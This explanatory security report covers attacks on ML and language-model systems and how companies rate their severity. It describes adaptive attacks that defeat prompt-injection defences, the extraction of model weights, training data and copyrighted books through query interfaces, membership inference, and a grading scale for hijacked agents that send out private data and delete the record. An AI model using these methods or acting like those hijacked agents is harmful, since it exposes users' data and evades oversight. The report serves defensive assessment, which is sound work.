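Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack program. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, used large amounts of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives results for some of the prompt injection defences.

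| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
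| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool commands | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed as few as 1% to succeed, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues did not study what resources an attacker would need to reach the higher rates, so their results show that the defences can fail but do not show that any spammer could defeat them. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

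Checks in ordinary code can hold up better, since an attacker's wording can't change the rules they apply. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions allowed no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. But some leaks may have gone uncounted, because the filter and the program that counted leaks both looked for exact matches. A secret spelled backwards could have escaped both. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

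They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but their data include a partial exception. When they combined all the other defences and left out the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was too low to include even one of the three secrets. Several imperfect defences together can therefore reduce the damage. Keeping passwords out of the prompt is a simpler remedy for this problem, and Deep and colleagues also recommend it. That doesn't help an email assistant, which has to read private messages and so needs limits on where it can send them.

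David C recommends logging failed tool commands as well, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failures can give early warning. This works when the attacker practises on the victim's system. If the same assistant is on sale to the public, the attacker can practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that works.

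## Attacks that extract training data, model weights or user inputs

An outsider with an ordinary account can also use a model's answers to learn about the model, its training data or its other users. A threat model should list every field that the query interface returns and treat each one as a disclosure. A language model returns text, and some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next words, typically at most 20, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). The list should also include settings that callers can change, because they can alter what an output reveals. For each field, the team should record who needs it and what someone could learn by collecting a million of its values.

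### Six kinds of extraction

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* separates these attacks from ordinary information disclosure. In the attacks below, the attacker infers training data, model weights or user inputs from the model's answers. Copying the weights directly from a badly configured storage account is ordinary information disclosure.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker asks | What the attacker learns |
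|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A whole record, such as a letter | The model's score for that record | Whether the record was in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Most of a person's record | Scores for the record with each possible value of the missing field | The likely value, such as a diagnosis |
| Property inference | What kind of data the model learned from | Queries whose answers depend on the make-up of the data | A fact about the whole training set |
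| Training-data reconstruction | A class label, or the opening of a text | Which input scores highest for the label, or how the text continues | A typical member of the class, or the original text |
| Model extraction | The input format, and sometimes the type of model | Answers to many inputs | The weights, or a copy that behaves alike |
| Input extraction | That other people use the same service | Questions that may draw out their text | Part of what another user submitted |

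Microsoft also lists prompt extraction, in which the attacker recovers the operator's hidden instructions.

Ordinary prediction is easy to mistake for attribute inference. A model that has learned how age relates to illness can guess diagnoses for people who are not in its training data. Its guesses reveal something about the training records only if they are more accurate for people in those records than for similar people who are not.

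Property inference attacks reveal a fact about the training dataset as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that could reveal whether the machines producing the logs had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. An attacker might find that more useful than any single log entry.

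Reconstruction can mean either data extraction, which recovers individual training examples, or model inversion, which recovers what a class looks like in general. Inversion can still expose individuals when each class is one person, as in face recognition, because an input that the model confidently labels "Anna" may look like Anna.

An attacker can normally extract another user's inputs only through something the two users share, because a model's weights do not change while it answers. This could be a conversation history that the application failed to separate by user, or a model later retrained on users' messages.

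### Solving for the weights of a small model

Suppose a spam filter uses only two features of a message: x₁, the number of links, and x₂, the number of times it mentions money. It returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

This is a logistic model. The attacker knows the formula but not the weights w₁ and w₂ or the constant b. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

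Each answer is therefore a linear equation in three unknowns, and three suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 | b = −2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₁ = −0.5 + 2.0 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.2315 | −1.2 | w₂ = −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8 |

The solution is exact if the filter returns unrounded probabilities, and accurate to within 0.001 if it rounds them to four decimal places. The three queries must not lie on a straight line. For example, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal b and the sum of the weights, but not each weight. With b and both weights, a spammer can score any draft message without querying the filter.

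Copying a logistic model takes one more query than the model has features, however much data the owner paid to collect. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their test models, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. They also used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model they had trained on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. A small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries to copy, and the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs.

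Extracting a model can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. For a face recognition model covering 40 people, reconstructing the faces directly would have taken about 20,600 queries each, or some 800,000 in total. Tramèr and colleagues instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer.

### Part of a production language model

Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large language model through its query interface. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes attacks that recover a model's internal components from attacks that copy its behaviour. An attacker copies behaviour by training a new model on the target model's answers, which produces a usable model without revealing the original weights.

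Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of a language model from its outputs. This layer turns h internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. If h were 2, every list of 100,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, so a third list would add no new information. The attacker collects lists until new ones stop adding information, and h is the number of lists that did add some. The same lists give the layer's weights, up to an unknown mixing of the h internal numbers.

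OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five likeliest words, but it let callers raise the scores of words they chose. The researchers raised four words at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed fifth word. A complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 words would take 25,000 queries this way, though they also found more efficient methods.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the hidden dimension, h, of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions and asked them not to publish the values. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. They saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The attack combined two convenient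 API features that nobody had regarded as secrets, so a review that considered each field separately could easily miss it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Showing only the top few probabilities may protect a model less than it appears to, as *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) explains. If a service returns true probabilities and the visible ones add up to 0.98, the attacker is missing only 0.02 of the distribution at that point in the text.

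### How certain a membership test makes the attacker

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so a simple test of whether a record was in the training data is to check whether its loss is low. This often fails because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. The likelihood ratio attack, introduced by Carlini, Chien and colleagues, corrects for this. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, some with the record and some without, then checks which group's losses on the record better match the target model's loss.

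Suppose a test identifies 10% of members, and 1% of an attacker's candidates are members. Among 100,000 candidates, 1,000 are members and 99,000 are not.

| | 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged | 1% of non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | 990 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 100 / 199, about 50% | 100 / 1,090, about 9% |
| Accuracy on a test set that is half members | 54.95% | 54.50% |

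The two tests have almost the same average accuracy, but one test's flags are right half the time and the other's about one time in 11. Accuracy on the real candidates is no more informative, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right 99% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on an image classifier. Guessing that images with low losses were in the training set gave 60% accuracy when half the images were members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which were the strongest candidates for membership, the guess was right only 48% of the time. The attack was much better at identifying images that were not in the training set, which seldom harms anyone.

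How often a flag is right depends as much on the share of members among the candidates as on the test. If half the candidates are members, flags from the two tests in the table would be right 99% and 91% of the time. Researchers often report results on such sets, but *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more realistic case, in which the training set is a hospital's patients during an epidemic and the candidates are everyone in the city.

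A severity rule therefore has to account for how certain the attacker becomes about a real person. Microsoft counts these inferences as vulnerabilities only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", and then rates them by the sensitivity of the data. Its announcement does not set a threshold. A single threshold would be hard to defend, because raising the chance that someone attended a psychiatric clinic from 1% to 50% could do serious harm, while the same increase for a public web page would not. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues left membership inference to Microsoft's privacy staff.

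### Whether membership inference works on large language models

Language models see most of their training documents only once or a few times among billions, so each document affects the model only slightly and is hard to detect. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that the reported success of membership inference on language models is largely an artefact of how people built the test sets. Many early studies that reported good results used old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members, so a test could tell the two groups apart by their dates and topics. Other researchers then beat the published attacks on such sets with classifiers that never used the model.

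Poor results on fairer tests might also have been due to weak attacks. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked this by training more than 4,000 models to run the likelihood ratio attack properly. They measured AUC, the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. In one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the dataset and trained on it twice.

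Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts that were in the training data with texts that weren't, by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. Of the 18 attacks tested, two tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary program can compress it, and it scored 0.63 on the smallest model, which has about a billion weights.

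*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) also matched documents by how difficult they were for the model beforehand, and the compression attack's score fell to 0.52 on a version of the same small model. Part of the attack's earlier success may therefore have come from differences in difficulty.

Banaei and colleagues measured the trace that a training document leaves in a model. They repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments), choosing by coin flip which document of each matched pair to include. They then compared the resulting model with the original public one, which was trained on otherwise identical data in the same order. For documents inserted once, this comparison gave an AUC of 0.77 but caught only 3.8% of members (documents in the training data) while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. At those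 rates, a flag would be right 79% of the time if half the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. No real attacker has that comparison model, although one trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well.

Some documents are much easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the same method identified 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. It identified 79% of papers inserted eight times, though this figure is rough because the test had only about 100 pairs. Evidence also adds up across a collection, and thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection.

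That last result could help a publisher who suspects a company of training on its archive, but only if the publisher can compare the archive with similar documents that were not in the training data. Scientific papers outside the training data also became more predictable to the model, and this effect was larger than the effect of including a particular paper. Without that comparison, the publisher might prove only that the model was trained on something on the same subject.

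### Recovering memorised text

A model may reproduce some of its training documents even when an attacker has only weak evidence of whether the average document was in the training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could detect that an example was in the training data and how easily one could extract it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200. The model rarely output training text in normal conversation, so they found a prompt that caused it to stop responding like a chatbot and produce training text 150 times as often. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

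In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four later models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word.

| Model | Altered prompts tried before it complied | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
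| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These figures come from the most successful settings for each model, so they cannot be used to rank the models by risk. Most attempts on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended.

Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes use that access to extract its training data, an attack that a threat model covering only the chat window would miss. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels made models recite long passages of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on computer-written stories had almost no such effect, probably because Woolf's books were in the models' training data and fine-tuning on them made other memorized text easier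 to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes earlier researchers recovering pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning, and considers it very plausible that the method would extract much more from today's leading models.

A passage that matches training data does not always prove extraction, since a model can complete a standard legal notice or repeat text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring how readily the model produces similar text that was not in its training data, and counting a passage as extracted only if the model is clearly more likely to produce it than the similar text. This matters for severity because a plausible but invented medical record does not disclose anyone's data.

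### Rounding and rate limits

Rounding the returned probabilities has few drawbacks but gives little protection on its own. If the two-feature filter rounded its scores to 0.12, 0.38 and 0.23, the attacker would still get −1.99, 1.50 and 0.78 instead of −2.0, 1.5 and 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on this kind of attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still worked far better than attacks using labels alone. Removing the probabilities raised the average for simple linear models to about 2,050 queries, which is about 50 times as many but still practical for an attacker. Marshall and colleagues expected most honest callers to manage without the extra decimals, but a customer who combines scores from several filters would lose accuracy. Neither rounding nor removing probabilities stops an attacker from extracting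 memorised text, because the model returns that text directly in its output.

Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues needed up to 20 million to recover the last layer of OpenAI's ada model. At 10,000 queries a day, that would take one account 2,000 days, but 1,000 accounts could do it in two days. To stop this, OpenAI would have to pool records of all its users' queries, which creates a privacy risk. A limit low enough to prevent a 41-query attack would also shut out ordinary customers, and testing whether a record was in the training data may take only one query.

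Monitoring is similarly difficult because, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out, each query may look plausible while the pattern becomes suspicious only over many requests. A company can look for such patterns, but it has to keep query logs and will sometimes block a heavy but honest user.

The 2024 attack is ten times cheaper when callers can both raise the scores of chosen words and see probabilities, so one defence is to forbid using the two together. Removing the score setting would protect more, but developers use it to keep a model's output within a required format.

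### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, S and S′ two datasets that differ by one record, and O any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of S, S′ and O,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ

In differential privacy, the privacy budget ε sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To provide this guarantee, developers cap each example's influence on the weights and add random noise at every training step.

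The definition limits membership tests. If δ is ignored, the share of members a test catches can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can catch at most 0.27% of members. If 1% of candidates are members, a flag would then be right at most 2.7% of the time. The test that caught 10% of members would be impossible unless ε were at least ln(100), or about 4.6. At ε = 8, the limit is loose enough that a flag could be right 97% of the time, although actual attacks may do much worse.

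The noise makes the model less accurate, and the cap particularly limits what it can learn from rare examples. Jayaraman and colleagues write that a privacy budget small enough for a meaningful guarantee rarely produces a useful model. But in their experiments, attacks succeeded against privately trained models only when the budget was well above that level. A budget that guarantees little may therefore still give some practical protection, but developers have to test for it.

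The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a letter appears eight times in the data and ε = 1 covers each copy, the limit for all eight copies together is ε = 8. Removing duplicates before training is therefore part of the defence.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole dataset or keep the model's weights secret. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, yet anyone can recover the weights with a few queries. Private training also does not protect what users type into the finished system, so the operator still has to keep each user's conversations separate from those of other users.

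## The conventional bug bar and the first severity ratings for ML attacks

A threat model of the spam filter or the email assistant gives the team a list of possible attacks, some far worse than others. In 2019, Microsoft already had a bug bar for ordinary flaws. Marshall and colleagues extended it to ML by matching each attack to a familiar kind of flaw.

### How the Windows bug bar works

Microsoft publishes the bug bar it uses for Windows. The table has separate parts for servers, for clients (software on a person's own computer) and, since January 2026, for hardware. For servers and clients, the rank depends mainly on five facts.

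The table groups flaws by type of threat, using the STRIDE categories without repudiation and adding one for bypassing a security feature. Only elevation of privilege, which includes running code of the attacker's choice, can be rated Critical. A leak of credit card numbers is rated Important, the same as a leak of email addresses, however many people it affects.

Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a general version of the table from the company's secure development process, rates a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server as Critical if a remote attacker can exploit it without an account, and Important if the attacker needs one. It notes that logging in leaves a record that can identify the attacker.

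Under the bug bar, opening a file or clicking a link in an email counts as normal use. Typing in a web address or clicking through a warning counts as "extensive" user interaction, which lowers remote code execution on a client from Critical to Important, but never below Important. The rating doesn't depend on whether the warning is clear or whether people are likely to ignore it.

**Persistence.** A change that survives a restart ranks above one that does not.

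The sample bug bar treats a feature as common if it is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users. It rates a lasting change to a server's data as Important in a common set-up and Moderate in a special one.

Three flaws from the Windows table show the procedure.

| | SQL injection lets a stranger run code | One network packet crashes a server | A picture crashes a photo viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
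| Threat type | Elevation of privilege | Denial of service | Denial of service |
| Part of the table | Server | Server | Client |
| Attacker's access | Remote, no account | Remote, no account | Can get a picture to the user |
| User interaction | None | None | Opening a file, which is normal use |
| Persistence | Makes no difference here | The whole system goes down | Ends when the user restarts the viewer |
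| Severity | Critical | Important | Low |

The default configuration does not affect these three ranks, but other details could change them. If the SQL injection required a login, it would be Important. If only a logged-in user could send the packet, the crash would be Moderate, unless it affected a high-value server such as the one that checks everyone's passwords. A picture that crashed the whole computer would be Moderate, and one that let its sender run code would be Critical, so an engineer has to find out why the viewer crashes before ranking the flaw.

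Microsoft also uses the ranks to advise customers how quickly to act. It recommends installing Critical updates immediately and Important ones at the earliest opportunity. It asks customers to consider installing Moderate updates and to evaluate whether they need Low ones.

### The ratings of November 2019

For each ML attack in their guide, Marshall and colleagues gave a "traditional parallel", a conventional security problem that it resembles, and a severity.

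| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Random misclassification | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Confidence reduction | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| Adversarial example in the physical world | Elevation of privilege; remote code execution | Critical |
| Targeted poisoning | An intruder's program that stays on a machine in the network | Critical |
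| Indiscriminate poisoning | Denial of service by a logged-in user against a high-value asset | Important |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference | A data privacy problem | None; passed to the privacy team |
| Model extraction | Read-only tampering, or disclosure of high-value information | Important for security-sensitive models; otherwise Moderate |
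| Reprogramming | Abuse of a service | Important to Critical |
| Recovery of training data by a malicious provider | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data; otherwise Moderate |
| Attack on the ML supply chain | A compromised outside component; an app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
| Backdoor planted by a training provider | A compromised security component or update system | Critical |
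| Exploitation of an ordinary software flaw | The same flaw | Up to Critical, depending on the flaw |

The parallels help a security analyst who has never seen a poisoned dataset understand that poisoned data, like an intruder's program, keeps doing harm until someone finds and removes it. The ratings for extraction and inversion also depend on the model's purpose or the data.

Some parallels were tentative. The one for model extraction ends with a question mark, and "read-only tampering" is nearly a contradiction, because tampering means changing something. Reprogramming could be rated as high as Critical, yet Marshall and colleagues thought staff would more likely disable the offender's account than open a security incident.

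In its present form, the companion page, known as the AI/ML bug bar (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), describes nine threats but gives no severities. It refers readers to Microsoft's later classification for AI systems. It also puts targeted and indiscriminate poisoning in one row, although the guide ranks them differently.

### Is a misclassified image like running code?

An attacker who runs code on someone's computer can usually read files, install programs and try to reach other machines, whereas one who gets an image misclassified controls only one answer to one input. Marshall and colleagues justified their parallel between the two by saying that the attacker "is now in control of your model", but elsewhere in the guide they wrote that perturbation does not necessarily end in elevation of privilege.

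The parallel holds when the model's output grants a right or when a program acts on that output without further checks. If a face recognition model controls who may unlock a phone, an attacker who makes it return the owner's name gains the owner's access. The parallel does not hold for a photo sorter that files a dog under "cats", because the error gives nobody new rights.

Even where the parallel fits, ML attacks would often rank lower in the conventional table. Marshall and colleagues observed that many ML attacks begin with legitimate access to a query interface. If that access requires an account, the table rates elevation of privilege on a server as Important, not Critical.

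The parallel with temporary denial of service has a similar problem. Microsoft's sample table rates an anonymous attack of this kind as Moderate in a common set-up, Low in a special one, and Important only with "amplification", when a small effort causes a much larger or longer disruption. A flood of false alarms that occupies a security team for hours might qualify, but one wrong label for one query would not. The parallel with indiscriminate poisoning works better, because the damage lasts until someone retrains the model, and the sample table also rates a lasting attack on a high-value asset as Important.

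The ratings for leaked data are also inconsistent. Personal data is rated Critical when it is recovered by model inversion, but Important when a malicious provider recovers it or an ordinary server leaks it. A person whose medical record gets out suffers the same loss in each case. One could argue that a provider is easier to identify and sue than an anonymous outsider, but the guide doesn't make that argument.

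Some of the ranks depended on where the model was used. In the guide's example of a physical attack, someone shines coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car no longer recognises it. Because any wrong answer will do, this is a random misclassification, which is ranked Important. It is also a physical attack, which is ranked Critical. The higher rank makes sense because the car may drive into a junction, but that danger comes from using the model in a car, and the attacker's method is the same under either rank.

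### The same attack on different systems

One ML engineer interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" The answer depends on how the system is used as well as on the type of attack. Yet the 2019 ratings make targeted misclassification Critical whether it puts a holiday picture in the wrong album or makes a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit. Microsoft's practice of rating the worst theoretical outcome partly justifies this, since a general-purpose image model might end up in a vehicle. But a team rating its own photo sorter knows it won't be used in a vehicle, so a rating based on the risk of a crash doesn't help them.

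Attacks can also have very different effects on products that do the same job. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used stickers to try to hide signs from the recognition systems of four popular car models. They developed the stickers on public recognition models, as an outsider would, and tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car. The attack had no effect in 28 combinations, but at least one attack worked every time against a particular function of a commercial system. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original studies of the attacks.

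One likely reason is that the commercial systems had a memory outside the recognition model. Once they detected a sign, they remembered it until the car had passed, so a hiding attack had to succeed at every moment when a detection could register. Suppose a car checks for the sign 20 times as it approaches, and the results are independent. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of checks would hide it throughout only 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰). An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so one that works in 10% of checks would succeed on 88% of approaches (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real checks are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

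The same memory thus protects against one attack and helps another, and the model alone isn't enough to tell which. The car's response also matters, since some systems only display the sign to a driver, who may notice the mistake, while others brake or change speed automatically.

Severity can even change while the model stays the same, and a table organised by attack type cannot record that change. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) pointed out that stickers on stop signs were not a vulnerability in ML systems before self-driving cars existed.

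For agents, one alternative is to grade their actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale based on the worst action in the agent's log, with extra weight for escalating chains of actions. The lowest grade, L0, applies if the agent only carried out the user's harmless request or refused the injected one. The highest, L6, applies if the agent sent private content to an outside address and then deleted the record of the message. In a test with this scale, one defence had a reported attack success rate of zero but still let through a harmful action. AI models used as judges mostly agreed with the scale, although they tended to miss the escalating chains.

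The scale describes what happened in a test, which may be less severe than the worst that could happen. An agent that only read a file might have sent it elsewhere if the attacker had asked it to. A team using a bug bar has to consider that possibility, so it would need to check the agent's permissions as well as its log.

The current Windows bug bar gives a flaw the rank of a more serious type of vulnerability if the flaw can combine with something the software does by design to produce that vulnerability. If a hidden sentence in an email makes an assistant use its intended ability to forward mail to send out private messages, the result is information disclosure, which is Important. If the same sentence makes a coding agent run a stranger's program without asking anyone, the result is remote code execution, which is Critical. The photo sorter has no such feature to combine with. Applied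 to ML, this rule would rank an attack by its result, so nobody would need to decide what a misclassification resembles.

However, the bar's treatment of warnings would be a problem, because the flaw would drop to Important if the coding agent first asked its user to approve the command, even if the user approved the request without reading it.

### Assumptions that fail for machine learning

The conventional bug bar works best for flaws that engineers can find in the code, reproduce on demand and remove with a patch. Each of these conditions can fail for some ML systems, but not for all.

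#### A clear fault in the code

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a missing check on input. A model's errors usually can't be traced to one such mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) attributes them to a complex interaction between the training data and the training method. The report, based on a workshop of security, ML and legal specialists, also finds deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, sunglasses make face recognition harder, but most people who wear them are not attacking the system.

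When a team can't point to a faulty line of code, it needs another standard. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as a security policy, which an attacker violates by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. Suppose a mail service accepts that its filter will miss 2% of spam. One missed message wouldn't show that the policy had been violated, but a way of rewording messages that gets 60% of them through clearly would. Someone reporting this flaw therefore has to supply a measurement, whereas a single working example could be enough to report an SQL injection. Spring and colleagues add that security analysts may find such statistical policies hard to reason about.

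#### Reproducibility

In Sullivan's SQL injection example, the developer and the tester agreed only on reproducibility, which both scored 10 because the attack worked every time. An attack that fools a classifier with fixed weights usually works every time too, until the company retrains the classifier. Musser and colleagues note that some companies update their models so often that a vulnerability may soon disappear, and that an attack on one customer's adapted version of a model may fail on another's.

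Language models add randomness. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, and setting it to zero is meant to remove that chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at zero, with identical prompts, GPT-4o mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. The answers at zero shared most of their words, and an attack could succeed in every run even if no two answers were identical.

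Hardware can also affect whether an attack is reproducible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how the probabilities of individual words varied between runs on several kinds of chip. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that almost always works should therefore be easy to confirm on another machine, while one that works only some of the time may not be.

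The conventional table has no entry for how often an attack works. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which pays for reports of certain AI risks, requires that text from an outsider hijack a user's agent at least 50% of the time. This keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes. Reproducibility is a reasonable test of whether a report is genuine, but a poor measure of how much harm the attack could do. An email that hijacks one agent in ten falls below the threshold, yet it could do great harm if many agents read it.

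#### A patch that removes the flaw

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place and reduces its effects. They found no known way to train a model by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, so that attackers cannot force misclassifications. Sinha and colleagues write that a decade of research on adversarial images has brought little progress. Retraining can help against a particular attack, but it may be expensive and may make the model worse on ordinary inputs.

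Verifying the repair is also hard. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues did not know how a company would confirm that a patched model performed as well as the old one without sharing its weaknesses. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after people manipulated it into offensive behaviour, but a company can't easily withdraw a model already running on customers' devices.

Comparing an ML attack to a conventional flaw can therefore be accurate about the damage but misleading about the fix. David C calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because, of the two, only SQL injection has a known complete fix.

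ML flaws differ only in degree from those in conventional systems, which can also be hard to fix. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors with no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. The conventional process can also work for flaws in ML. Spring and colleagues cite one in Apple's Face ID that received a CVE identifier and that Apple fixed by improving the models.

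Severity ranks are less useful when flaws have no general fix. If every image model is open to perturbation and every such flaw is Critical, a rule that Critical flaws must be fixed before release would block the release of every image model. If the company exempts all these flaws, the rank no longer helps anyone choose between them. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable problem as a class of weakness and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. For the email assistant, the weakness would be the model's general susceptibility to prompt injection. One vulnerability would be a stranger's ability to send an email that makes the assistant forward the user's files to any address. The team can rank this vulnerability and close it by restricting the recipients.

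## Microsoft's current severity rules for AI vulnerabilities

On August 8, 2023, Microsoft announced a severity table for AI systems, known informally as the AI bug bar. It ranks attacks by their effect on other users or by the sensitivity of the data they reveal, so engineers no longer have to decide which conventional flaw an attack resembles. The table covers image classifiers as well as language models. It adds to Microsoft's existing bug bars, which still apply to ordinary flaws in AI products.

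Andrew Paverd, who wrote the announcement, explained the table's purpose in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Microsoft has to define a bug before it can pay outsiders for reporting one, and both sides need common terms for what a flaw affects and how severe it is. Paverd judged prompt injection by its effect. Microsoft will deal with it immediately if it harms other users, but if it only makes the AI behave slightly differently, Microsoft first has to decide whether it meets the bar at all.

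### Prompt injection and input perturbation

A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker send out another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to click something. If the attack only influences the model's output, Microsoft gives it no severity rating and assesses it separately as a content-related issue, under its principles for responsible AI. Microsoft groups prompt injection and input perturbation, its name for adversarial perturbation, under "inference manipulation". It applies the same rules to both because, it says, severity depends on the resulting security impact.

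For example, a hidden sentence that makes an email assistant forward private mail is rated Critical. If a chatbot with no mailbox or tools reads the same sentence, the worst result is a strange answer, which has no severity.

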